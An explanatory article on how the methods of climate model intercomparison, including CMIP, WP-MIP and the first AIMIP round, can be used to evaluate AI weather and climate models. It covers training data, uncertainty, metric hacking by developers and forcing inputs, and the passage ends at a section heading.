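# Evaluating AI scientific forecasters with the methods of climate model intercomparison

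## What are AI weather and climate models, and what would it mean to trust one?

An AI weather model forecasts the coming days or weeks from patterns in past weather data. An AI climate model uses the same approach to estimate the statistics of weather over years and decades, such as average temperature, seasonal rainfall and the frequency of heat waves. Both are alternatives to physics-based models, which solve equations of motion, heat and moisture and which weather services have used since the 1950s. AI models need far less computing power to run, and for forecasts of up to two weeks they now match or beat physics-based models on many measures. Their record on climate is much shorter. Climate scientists have already spent four decades judging physics-based models whose most important predictions nobody can check yet. Their methods, above all common experiments that many groups run in the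 same way, are a natural starting point for judging AI models too.

### How the models work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into layers of grid cells and stores the temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in each cell. It uses equations to calculate how fast these values are changing, moves the whole atmosphere forward by a few minutes, and repeats. With a ten-minute step, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 rounds. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas called parameterisations. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) counts the formulas for turbulence and clouds among the dominant sources of uncertainty in climate projections.

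Most AI models do without the equations. A neural network takes in the state of the atmosphere now, and often the state a few hours earlier, and returns the change over the next six to twelve hours. Beucler and colleagues write the step as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ (every variable in every cell), $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, $f_\theta$ is the network with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the hat marks a prediction. During training, developers feed in a state from an archive of past weather, compare the output with the archived state one step later, and adjust $\theta$ to shrink the difference. The model description *AIFS ENS v2*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), lists 300,000 training steps on the weather of 1979 to 2022 and 7,900 more on recent data. The full training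 takes about a week on 32 graphics processors. To make a forecast, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, and 60 steps of six hours each reach 15 days ahead.

For most models the archive is ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis. Raw observations could not replace it, because weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites cover the globe unevenly and measure different things. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that forecasters fill the gaps by combining the latest observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. The result, called an analysis, is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to decades of old observations, using one fixed version of the software. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere every hour, with a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 30 kilometres.

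AI models therefore learn from data produced partly by a physics-based model. ERA5 relies on that model where observations are sparse. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) score eight AI climate models against ERA5 and warn that observations poorly constrain its surface rainfall and some of its climate trends. Most AI weather models also start each forecast from an analysis. Beucler and colleagues conclude that if physics-based modelling deteriorated, AI models would lose their training data, starting points and benchmarks.

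The eight models that Henn and colleagues compare follow three main designs. ACE2.1-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts step by step as in the equation above, on a grid of about one degree. To simulate the climate of recent decades, its developers supply observed sea surface temperatures, which replace the model's own values in every cell that is mostly ocean. A run from October 1978 to the end of 2024 takes more than 67,000 six-hour steps. Each step builds on the last, so small errors can add up, and many AI weather models drift from a realistic climate or become unstable after several months. The main attraction of AI models is their speed. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2, an earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5, runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates. They attribute much of the speed advantage of AI models to longer time steps and fewer variables.

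NeuralGCM, from Google Research, is a hybrid model. Its physics core solves the equations for the large-scale flow, and a neural network estimates the effects of processes the core leaves out. To calculate rainfall, the model uses the core's water budget to determine the difference between rain and evaporation in each column of air. A network estimates the evaporation, and the model adds this estimate to the difference to get the rainfall. If the result is negative, the program adjusts the evaporation until the budget balances. A purely learned model doesn't enforce a water budget unless its developers build one in.

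NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 generates complete, plausible snapshots of the atmosphere from a map of sea surface temperatures and a few other inputs, without stepping forward in time. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a finished sample by repeated refinement. Because no snapshot depends on the one before, the model cannot drift, but storms also do not travel from one snapshot to the next, and monthly averages vary too little. For the comparison, the developers smoothed the sequence by correlating the noise behind successive three-hourly snapshots, with the correlation halving every 24 hours. Henn and colleagues do not expect this to make the atmosphere move correctly, which they think would take step-by-step training.

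### AI models in daily use

By December 2026 several forecasting centres were running AI models every day, generally alongside a physics-based one. ECMWF runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) four times a day, both as a single forecast and as a set of 51. It brought the second version of both into service on 12 May and stopped its real-time runs of models from outside developers (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, runs a single AI forecast called AIGFS, an AI ensemble called AIGEFS, and a combined ensemble called HGEFS. According to Carrier Management (2026), a trade magazine, HGEFS pools 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones and beat both groups in initial tests. Germany's weather service launched its own model, AICON, in March (DWD, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026),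 trained on a German reanalysis instead of ERA5. ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) also mentions operational AI models from the Norwegian and Finnish institutes. The British Met Office's FastNet model is not yet operational, although *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* reports that it is about as accurate as the Met Office's physics-based global model on common measures. Longer-range AI forecasts are at an earlier stage, and ECMWF's six-week system, described in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), is experimental.

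### Forecasts and projections

Each of these forecasts can be checked within days or weeks. The US National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced public web pages that plot how the American AI models perform against observations and analyses. To test a model without waiting for new weather, developers use hindcasts, which are "forecasts" of past events. The Met Office, for instance, tested FastNet on Hurricane Ian of 2022 and Storm Ciarán of 2023.

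Unlike a forecast, a climate projection describes what the climate would do under a given forcing, which is an outside influence that the modeller supplies as input, such as a rise in greenhouse gases or a map of sea surface temperatures. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against observations, and nobody ever will be able to if emissions differ from those it assumes. Some projections describe conditions that can never occur. For example, to work out how much of a heat wave is due to human activity, scientists simulate the past century without the rise in greenhouse gases.

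Skill at forecasting weather does not establish skill at projecting climate, as ECMWF's AIFS shows. The inputs ECMWF lists for AIFS ENS v2 include the state of the atmosphere, terrain, incoming sunlight and the time of year, but not carbon dioxide. This omission hardly matters for a fifteen-day forecast, because carbon dioxide barely changes in that time and the starting state already reflects the warming to date. The model can therefore earn excellent daily scores without being able to compute the effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

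Adding the missing input does not solve the problem by itself, because the historical record contains only one course of events, in which greenhouse gases and temperature rose together. Beucler and colleagues give the example of clouds, which respond to warmth and, separately, to the effect of carbon dioxide on infrared radiation. A network that learns only from the record can attribute changes caused by one to the other and still fit every year. The mistake would show up only when the two no longer rose together, as would happen if somebody cooled the planet artificially while the gas stayed in the air.

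Developers usually train a step-by-step model to reduce its error over a few days at most, but a climate model has to get the statistics of decades right. ACE2's developers tracked both short-range error and climate accuracy during training, running eight five-year simulations after each pass through the data to check the climate. The version with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate.

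Bad weather forecasts can still expose faults in processes that also matter for climate. The Climate Modeling Alliance entered CliMA, the hybrid model it is building, in a forecasting contest with targets three and four weeks ahead, and quickly found errors in the stratosphere and around sea ice. Many of the resulting changes stayed in later versions of the model. But even a good forecast doesn't show how a model would respond to a forcing outside the range of its training data.

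Physics-based models share part of this problem, since no observations exist of the climates they project either. The argument for trusting them is that the laws of physics will be the same in a warmer world. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, accept this argument but show that it leaves a lot open. Most physics-based climate models explicitly conserve only mass and, to a lesser degree, energy, and conservation puts no useful limit on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. One way around the shortage of data is to train an AI model on the output of a physics-based model that has simulated warmer climates. Such an emulator can be tested on further simulations, but passing those tests shows only that it matches the physics-based model, which may itself differ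 from the Earth.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose a commuter wants to know how long the drive to work will take in ten years. The answer depends on whether the city builds a tram line, which nobody has decided yet. It also depends on chance events on the morning in question, such as red lights and breakdowns. Finally, it depends on the traffic model used to convert the number of cars into minutes, because two competent engineers would build different models.

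Climate projections have three main sources of uncertainty. Scenario uncertainty is about future forcing, mainly how much people will emit. Internal variability arises because the atmosphere and ocean are chaotic, so two runs of one model under the same forcing produce different storms, different El Niño years and, for a decade or so, even different regional trends. Structural uncertainty is about how to build the model. The relative importance of the three depends on the question. For example, the choice of emissions scenario matters far more for projections of 2090 than of 2030.

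Scientists study internal variability with an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting state, random noise, settings or model. DWD's *Verifikation von Wettermodellen* (2026) explains that weather services derive probabilities from ensembles: if 10 of 51 runs produce frost, the raw estimate is about 20 percent. AI models can produce large ensembles with little computing power, but the spread of those ensembles needs checking. Beucler and colleagues report that models trained on reanalyses can have a muted butterfly effect, meaning that small initial differences don't grow as they would in the real atmosphere. An ensemble that relied only on such differences would look too certain. Many AI ensembles also give each run its own random input, so their spread depends on how well training has calibrated that noise.

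Comparing differently built models is the only way to get even a hint of structural uncertainty. A thousand runs of one model, however well calibrated, reveal nothing about it, just as the commuter could repeat the first engineer's calculation for every possible morning without learning what the second engineer would have done.

### Trust for a stated purpose

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can verify a numerical model of the Earth. They used "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is possible only for a closed system, where everything that affects the outcome is known. Natural systems are open, so some inputs are always missing or uncertain. A match with observations does not prove a model true, because two errors can cancel and quite different models can produce the same match. The three concluded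 that observations can confirm a model only to some degree.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that evidence can support the hypothesis that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. There is little point in testing whether the model as a whole is true, because every climate model contains simplifications that its builders know to be false. The purpose has to be specific, such as estimating the rise in global temperature by 2100 to within half a degree, under a stated path of emissions. A model could be adequate for that and useless for predicting rainfall in one valley. Anyone who cites a good score as a reason to trust a model therefore needs to argue that the score is relevant to the purpose at hand.

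The statement should also include the conditions of use. ECMWF (2026) reports that the AIFS produced significantly worse forecasts when started from an improved analysis that ECMWF knew to be more accurate. ECMWF recovered the lost skill only by retraining the model on analyses of the new kind. The model's earlier good scores had shown that it was adequate for forecasts started from the old kind of analysis.

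Parker's view does not remove the obstacle that Oreskes and colleagues described. Adequacy for a ten-day forecast can be tested directly every day, but adequacy for a projection has to be argued from indirect evidence, whose possible strength varies with the use. Ullrich and colleagues, who consider the applications of climate models separately, think AI models could prove more skilful than physics-based ones for predictions from weeks to a decade ahead, because they learn directly from observations. For tipping points, they call the role of AI models "unclear", because the subject lies so far outside the data that it may require physics-based modelling at a fundamental level.

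## How does a model intercomparison project work?

Much of the indirect evidence about climate models comes from intercomparison projects, in which many groups run the same experiment and publish the output in one format. The idea came from weather forecasting, where modellers began comparing forecasts soon after they built the first global models in the 1950s. From the early 1970s, an international committee, the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation, coordinated the comparisons. Climate modellers took up the idea in the 1980s. Unlike forecasters, they could not find a model's errors by checking its predictions against each day's weather.

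### From Cess's comparison to CMIP7

In the early 1980s, climate models gave widely different estimates of how much a rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and nobody knew why. Robert Cess, an atmospheric scientist at Stony Brook, organised a comparison to find the cause, with funding from the US Department of Energy. Modelling groups applied the same change in sea surface temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models and reported how the planet's energy balance responded. The sensitivity to warming implied by these responses varied roughly threefold across the models. The results were nearly the same in cloud-free conditions, so most of the difference had to come from clouds.

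The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed in 1989. It was based at the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), a new programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Each group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, one value for the strength of sunlight and one for carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). Livermore also offered computer time. For many groups this was the first chance to run a model for more than one simulated year, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. By 1995, 31 groups, almost the whole field, had taken part.

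A model that receives ocean temperatures as input cannot project how much the ocean will warm. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) therefore compares models that join an atmosphere to a simulated ocean. Its first phase, in the mid-1990s, looked only at simulations of a steady present-day climate, and its second added a steady rise in carbon dioxide. CMIP3 introduced simulations of the twentieth century and scenarios for the twenty-first. The organisers skipped a formal CMIP4 to match the numbering of the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of the current phase. The figures below, from Durack and colleagues, show how fast the project grew.

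| Phase | Planning began | Operations began | Experiments | Unique data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 1999 | 2 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 2004 | 12 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 2011 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 2018 | 322 | over 16 petabytes |

### What the rules prevent

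The common experiment stops people from mistaking a difference in set-up for a difference between models. If one group doubles carbon dioxide in a single step and another raises it slowly, comparing their warming figures reveals little about whose model is more sensitive. An experiment can also be small enough to test one component. In the 1980s, a comparison of the computer codes that calculate infrared radiation found that their results for clear skies differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide adds only about 4 watts per square metre.

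A project needs common forcing for the same reason. A simulation of the past century can come out too warm because the model is too sensitive, or because its developers assumed too little cooling from industrial haze. CMIP removes the second possibility by giving every group the same histories of greenhouse gases, particles, land use, volcanic eruptions and sunlight. The simulated climate can also drift just because the historical run has volcanoes and the baseline run has none. For CMIP7, the organisers therefore supply the average volcanic haze of 1850 to 2021 for the baseline run.

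Groups can choose among most CMIP experiments, but every group must complete a set called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for "climate"). This prevents groups from entering only the experiments that suit their models. To enter CMIP6, a group had to run the four DECK experiments and a historical simulation. The table gives the CMIP7 versions of these five runs.

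| Run | What the group does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| amip | Simulates 1979–2021 with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice | Finding errors in the atmosphere model |
| piControl | Holds forcing at pre-industrial levels for 400 years or more | Measuring drift and internal variability |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Quadruples carbon dioxide at once and runs for 300 years | Estimating the eventual warming |
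| 1pctCO2 | Raises carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year for 150 years | Estimating the warming along the way |
| historical | Applies the estimated forcing of 1850–2021 | Comparing the model with the observed record |

Each phase repeats the DECK experiments, so a group can also use them to check whether its new model is better than its old one. CMIP7 makes the historical run part of the DECK and adds three 30-year atmosphere-only runs, for a total of eight experiments. The new runs measure how strongly a given change in carbon dioxide or pollution disturbs each model's energy balance. The size of this disturbance differs between models even when the gas concentrations are identical. CMIP's documentation lists ten experiments because it separately counts the versions in which a model calculates carbon dioxide from emissions.

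Without a standard output format, an analyst could easily compare numbers that mean different things. Heat flowing into the ground might be positive in one model's files and negative in another's. Rainfall might be given per hour in one and as a total since the run began in another. By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files from dozens of models in a variety of formats. CMIP3 was the first phase to require standard names, units and labels throughout, so that "pr" always means the precipitation rate. An analyst could then write one program and run it on every model's output. Reformatting was a burden for modelling groups, and PCMDI wrote software to help them.

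Because the archive is open, a model's builders no longer control its results. Before the intercomparison projects, a modelling group and its close collaborators usually did all the analysis of its output, and outsiders saw only what the group chose to publish. In AMIP and the early phases of CMIP, researchers had to register a project to get the data, but CMIP3 made the data available to anyone. Today modelling groups routinely release their output, and outsiders do most of the analysis. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a flaw, and they examine aspects of the climate that the builders never thought to check.

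Over the years PCMDI and others have turned many of these analyses into standard evaluation software. The PCMDI Metrics Package scores average climate, extremes and recurring patterns such as El Niño, ESMValTool covers similar ground, and separate packages exist for land, oceans and tropical cyclones. To show that such tools can handle AI models, Ullrich and colleagues ran the PCMDI package on a version of the AI climate model ACE alongside the CMIP6 models. For each variable the package reports a relative error,

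$$r_m = \frac{E_m - E_{\text{med}}}{E_{\text{med}}}$$

where $E_m$ is the error of model $m$ and $E_{\text{med}}$ is the median error of all the models. A value of 0.2 means an error 20 percent larger than the median. It doesn't tell a user whether the median model is good enough for anything.

### WP-MIP: comparing AI and physics-based weather models

The World Meteorological Organization's Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) applies these rules to AI, physics-based and hybrid models. Its planners discussed it at a meeting of the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation in autumn 2024. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe its design and first results in the paper *WP-MIP*. By then, eleven institutions had contributed ten physics-based models, six AI models and two hybrids.

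Each group makes 122 global ten-day forecasts, starting one every three days from 1 January to 29 December 2024. The three-day gap makes the forecasts roughly independent, since a forecast made six hours after another would mostly repeat its errors. The organisers chose 2024 because many AI models had been trained on weather up to 2022, then adjusted on somewhat later data, and a model tested on weather from its training data could score well by reproducing what it memorised. Avoiding this limits the test to a single year, which contains few examples of any rare event and only one set of background conditions in the tropical oceans.

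The checklist for contributors, which ECMWF hosts, shows how specific the rules have to be. Contributors put every forecast on the same grid of 1,440 by 721 points, with fields every six hours at up to 17 pressure levels. Downward fluxes count as positive, and precipitation is totaled from the start of the forecast. AI models that produce only some of the requested fields can still take part.

WP-MIP has two streams. In the "own initial condition" stream, each centre starts its forecasts from its own analysis, its best estimate of the current atmosphere. In the "same initial condition" stream, everyone starts from ECMWF's analysis. With both, one can split the gap between two forecasting systems into two parts. Suppose the German weather service's physics-based model has error $a$ when started from the German analysis and $b$ when started from ECMWF's, while ECMWF's model has error $c$ from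 its own analysis. Then

$$a - c = (a - b) + (b - c)$$

The German model is the same in $a$ and $b$, so $a - b$ is the effect of the starting conditions. Both models start from the same analysis in $b$ and $c$, so $b - c$ is the effect of the model.

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues scored the physics-based models' forecasts of temperature at the 500 hPa pressure level, about five and a half kilometres up, by root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). ECMWF's model led when every centre used its own analysis. All the other physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model's error became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model, so $b - c$ in the notation above was about zero. By this measure, the German service lagged because of its analysis, not its model. However, ECMWF's analysis also served as the truth in the scoring,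 which may favour forecasts that start from it.

The same subtraction is harder to interpret for AI models. The Canadian and American AI models also had lower errors from days three to seven when they started from ECMWF's analysis. They may have benefited from a more accurate starting state, or they may do better with ECMWF analyses because they trained partly on them. The second explanation has some support from ECMWF, where AIFS forecasts got worse when they started from a better but unfamiliar analysis. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues hope to separate the two effects with the German AI model, which trained on a German reanalysis, once its forecasts from ECMWF's analysis are available.

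The AI models did well on average error. Those that directly adopted the design of GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model, had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, whichever analysis they started from. ECMWF's AI model had lower errors still. The German AI model's errors grew faster than the others', which the organisers attributed to training it only on single three-hour steps and not on longer forecasts. Beyond day seven, the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) AI model had the lowest errors.

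The CMA model got there by smoothing. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm was and once where it wasn't. A forecast with no storm pays only once. A network that trains to reduce squared error therefore learns to leave out whatever it can't place. To measure how much the models left out, the organisers split the day-ten winds at 250 hPa, near the height of the jet stream, into waves of different sizes, and calculated for each size

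$$\gamma_k = \left( \frac{F_{1,k}/A_{1,k} + \dots + F_{N,k}/A_{N,k}}{N} \right)^{1/2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of waves that fit around the globe and $N$ is the number of forecasts. $F_{1,k}$ is the kinetic energy of waves of that size in the first forecast, $A_{1,k}$ is their kinetic energy in ECMWF's analysis for the same time, and so on up to forecast $N$. A value of 1 means the forecast has the right amount of activity at that size. A value of 0.5 means the winds are about half as strong as they should be, with a quarter of the energy.

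All six AI models had significantly too little energy at $k$ above 20, or in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. In the CMA model the loss began at $k = 5$, or about 8,000 kilometres, a scale that includes the largest waves in the jet stream. Its developers had trained it on forecasts out to day ten, and its output resembled the average of an ensemble more than any single state of the atmosphere. The German AI model kept the most small-scale activity of the six, mainly because its developers had trained it on single short steps. That training also let its errors grow quickly. Physics-based models mostly had the expected energy, but the Brazilian one lost energy across a wide range of sizes.

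Both hybrid models use a physics-based model for the full forecast and keep pulling its largest features towards an AI forecast, a method called spectral nudging. The Canadian hybrid nudges features larger than 2,500 kilometres. Its errors closely matched those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and it had nearly the energy of an ordinary physics-based model except around the nudging limit, where the AI forecast is already too smooth. Its forecasts also grew steadily colder with time, a fault inherited from the AI forecast and shared by most of the AI models. The German AI model, the only one of the six not trained on ERA5, had a stable temperature error, so the cooling may come from a mismatch between ERA5 and the analyses used for later training, though a single exception is weak evidence.

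### Intercomparisons and leaderboards

WeatherBench 2, which Stephan Rasp and colleagues published in 2024, is a leaderboard. It provides reference data and scoring code and displays each model's scores on a fixed set of variables. Developers can see how a model ranks within hours of finishing it, while a WP-MIP contributor has to produce and reformat a year of forecasts and then wait for others to analyse them. Such fast feedback has probably helped AI weather models improve so quickly.

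A ranking does not show why one model scores better than another, however. If two models start from different analyses, a leaderboard cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the analysis, because the models have not been run from the same one. A ranking by squared error at day ten would also put the CMA model first, although several models below it would be more useful to someone who wanted to know where storms might form. WeatherBench 2 does include measures of smoothness, so leaderboards and intercomparison projects differ partly in emphasis. But even a leaderboard with many measures contains only the checks its designers thought of, whereas the WP-MIP archive lets anyone devise new ones. For example, the organisers plan to look for physically impossible output. Some AI forecasts have contained negative rainfall, an error too small to change an average score much.

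Unlike a comparison of past forecasts, a real-time leaderboard guarantees that no model has trained on the weather it predicts. In the AI Weather Quest, which ECMWF has run since August 2025, teams submit forecasts for three and four weeks ahead in real time, under common rules, and ECMWF publishes rankings every week.

### The case for an independent organiser

Ullrich and colleagues wrote their recommendations in 2024, when AI climate models were few and each developer evaluated its own. They make five:

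1. Build on the experience of earlier intercomparisons, including their code, data and diagnostics.
2. Assemble simplified tests of basic physical behaviour.
3. Study AI models alongside the other tools of climate science, such as physics-based and simpler statistical models.
4. Develop an evaluation framework that scientists and users accept and can extend.
5. Find a trusted independent party to run regular comparisons of AI and physics-based models.

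On the third point, they warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong when it disagrees with the physics-based models, since those models have errors of their own. They also suggest comparing each emulator with the model it imitates, to see which errors it copied and which are new.

There are hundreds of ways to score a climate model, and a developer who may choose among them can nearly always find some on which the model looks good. An independent organiser that validates and collates the results can require everyone to report the same scores, including those on which their models do badly. Ullrich and several co-authors work at Livermore, the home of PCMDI, so they are recommending a role that their own laboratory has long played. Livermore also helps to build a climate model, the Energy Department's E3SM. WP-MIP is less independent still, because its lead organisers work at weather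 services that entered their own models. Its users are protected mainly by the open licence under which the forecasts are published, which lets a sceptic recompute any score. AIMIP, the comparison of AI climate models, is another test of how far openness can substitute for independence.

A well-known danger of a fixed list of scores is that developers will train for the list, which Ullrich and colleagues call "metric hacking". They recommend using many metrics and no overall score, because optimising all of them at once is nearly impossible. They also argue that, if the metrics were well defined, a group that managed it would have made its model more consistent with physics.

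WP-MIP partly supports the idea that using many metrics makes an evaluation harder to game. The CMA model did very well on squared error, but a check on its energy revealed the trade-off. A long list of metrics protects only if the metrics conflict, and twenty scores for temperature and wind at different heights may amount to three or four separate tests. AI developers can also optimise for many metrics at once more easily than the builders of physics-based models, who adjust a modest number of parameters by hand. A neural network has millions of parameters, and its developers can add a new metric to the quantity that training reduces. Christopher Subich and colleagues have already proposed a training method meant to remove the double penalty for misplaced storms. If it works, the next generation of models will pass the energy test, and evaluators will need other tests to find out whether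 the models' small-scale weather is realistic.

The claim that better scores mean better physics is harder to defend. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, point out that modellers can correct a model's global energy balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall in clouds. The balance then matches observations whether or not the crystals were the problem. More realistic physics can also lower a score. Dunne and colleagues note that the only CMIP6 model with explicit soil microbes was among the worst at reproducing soil carbon. Adding the microbes had exposed other errors, and a developer who cared only about the score would have taken the microbes out again. Ullrich and colleagues themselves warn that an AI model may reproduce past observations without learning the physics behind them, and most metrics in the standard packages compare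 models with past observations.

A stronger defence against metric hacking is to use tests that did not exist when the developers built their models. CMIP gets such tests almost by accident, because groups deposit their output and outsiders invent new diagnostics over the following years. Each diagnostic offers this protection only once, since developers will know about it in the next round. An independent organiser could provide the same protection deliberately by withholding some tests until all the entries are in.

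### What CMIP costs and where it falls short

CMIP is slow. CMIP6 began operating five years after planning started, and groups were still adding data in late 2024. In that time, an AI weather model may go through several versions. The second version of AIFS, for instance, came about fifteen months after the first.

It also takes a lot of computing. At the lengths given in the CMIP7 design, running the eight DECK experiments once takes more than 1,100 simulated years, not counting the time the simulated ocean needs to settle down. Optional experiments can take even more. *Decadal Climate Prediction Project (DCPP CMIP7)* (2024), a plan for a Norwegian model's part in one of them, allots 4,120 simulated years to the minimum set of runs. These would take an estimated 3.5 million hours of computing on the coarser version of the model and 10 million on the finer one. Modelling centres bear most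 of this burden, while much of the credit goes to the people who analyse the output. CMIP5 held up other research at some centres. In CMIP6, 22 subprojects each had their own requests, and many groups hurried to finish everything in time for the next IPCC report. CMIP7 has a short, optional list of experiments for the IPCC, which is meant to relieve the pressure.

Despite this effort, some errors have lasted through several generations of models. Many models still produce two bands of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific where there should be one, too little rain over the Amazon, and a Southern Ocean that is too warm. In recent decades the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled slightly while the west has warmed strongly, but the CMIP6 models on average show the opposite pattern. Ullrich and colleagues credit intercomparison with much of the progress in climate models over forty years. It very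 likely helped, but computers and satellite observations improved over the same years, and we can't observe how climate models would have developed without CMIP.

The errors may persist partly because intercomparisons are better at finding faults than at explaining them. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers that used CMIP5 output. Of these, 98 tried to interpret the models' results, and none looked in detail at the formulas inside the models that produced them. The open archive had made it easy to study a model without knowing how it worked. Cess's comparison did identify a cause, but he had designed the whole experiment around one question and could separate clear skies from cloudy ones. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also argue that CMIP has drawn effort towards the largest and most complicated models and away from simpler ones that are easier to understand.

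AI models need much less computing, but participants still have to agree on a protocol, reformat the output and analyse it. Developers will also soon train on data from 2024, which creates a problem that CMIP never had to the same degree. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect that future rounds may then need something other than a test on past weather, and its design is still undecided.

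## What did the first comparison of AI climate models find?

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) published the results of its first phase in May 2026. Six groups entered eight AI models, and each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 with observed sea surface temperatures as input. The models reproduced the average climate of those years well, but their estimates of how much the air had warmed differed. When the organisers asked for simulations with much warmer seas, three of the models simulated cooler land.

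Nikolay Koldunov of the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany and Christian Lessig of ECMWF proposed the project in late 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle led it. In *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification*, Christopher Bretherton (2025) told participants that the project was "not a beauty contest". He expected better models to appear before anyone had finished analysing the results.

### The experiment

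AIMIP follows the amip run of CMIP, so it tests only the atmosphere. Developers could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and the organisers reserved 2015 to 2024 for testing. Each group produced five runs from 1 October 1978 to the end of 2024, with the first three months as a settling-in period. The five runs give a rough idea of internal variability. Groups could choose how to make the runs differ. Some started them from five successive days, while others changed the random noise.

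The sea temperatures and sea ice came from a monthly dataset that Ai2 derived from ERA5. It was used instead of CMIP's standard dataset, which stopped in 2022 and whose method for filling in the days between monthly values sometimes produced negative amounts of sea ice. Groups submitted monthly averages for the whole period but daily values only for the first fifteen months and for 2024, because daily output from every run would have taken too much storage.

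Developers could have tuned their models on the test decade, since anyone can download ERA5 for those years. Bretherton's specification relied on the request "please don't game this" to discourage it.

| Model | Developer | How it produces a climate |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Steps forward six hours at a time |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather group | Steps forward using daily averages, with one best estimate per step |
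| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | Adds a generative network to ArchesWeather, which draws a random sample at each step |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Generates separate snapshots |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Steps forward, with values every six hours |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Steps forward one month at a time |
| NeuralGCM | Google Research | Combines a physics core with a network, on a 2.8-degree grid |
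| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Adds a network to NeuralGCM that refines the output to 1 degree |

For comparison, Henn and colleagues included one existing run of a physics-based model, the atmosphere component of CM4 from NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. That run ends in 2014, so it covers none of the test decade.

### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The amip runs of physics-based models now usually include the historical rise in greenhouse gases, but AIMIP barred developers from using carbon dioxide, or any other human influence on the planet's energy balance, as an input.

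This is because a network can infer the year from the carbon dioxide concentration. Apart from a seasonal cycle, the concentration has risen every year since 1979, so each value occurs only once. A value of about 365 parts per million corresponds to 1997 or 1998, when one of the strongest El Niños on record was under way. A network given this value can link it directly to the heat and rainfall of those two years, without learning how the atmosphere responds to a warm Pacific. It would score well on the training years, but concentrations after 2014 are higher than any in the training data, so it would have no memorised events to match to them.

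Ai2 had already run into the problem. According to Bretherton, adding carbon dioxide could improve a model's simulations within the training period but make them worse outside it. He expected the ban to do little harm, because most of the warming reaches the atmosphere through the sea temperatures. In a physics-based model with prescribed sea temperatures, the extra effect of carbon dioxide over this period is only a fraction of a degree, even on land. But the warming the models have to reproduce is only about one degree, so that fraction is not negligible.

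The ban doesn't remove the information entirely, because sea temperatures rose together with carbon dioxide. A network can therefore attribute to the sea some of the warming that the gas caused directly. One of the paper's referees calls this a "back-door". A network can infer the year less precisely from sea temperatures than from carbon dioxide, because the average sea temperature falls in some years and rises in others.

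The rule also limits what people can do with the models. Beucler and colleagues, who include three of the AIMIP authors, propose that AI climate models should at a minimum let users vary each forcing independently. A model without a carbon dioxide input can't do this for the most important forcing. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) concludes that none of the current emulators is a real climate model yet, partly because they don't respond to carbon dioxide.

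### How well the models simulated the recent past

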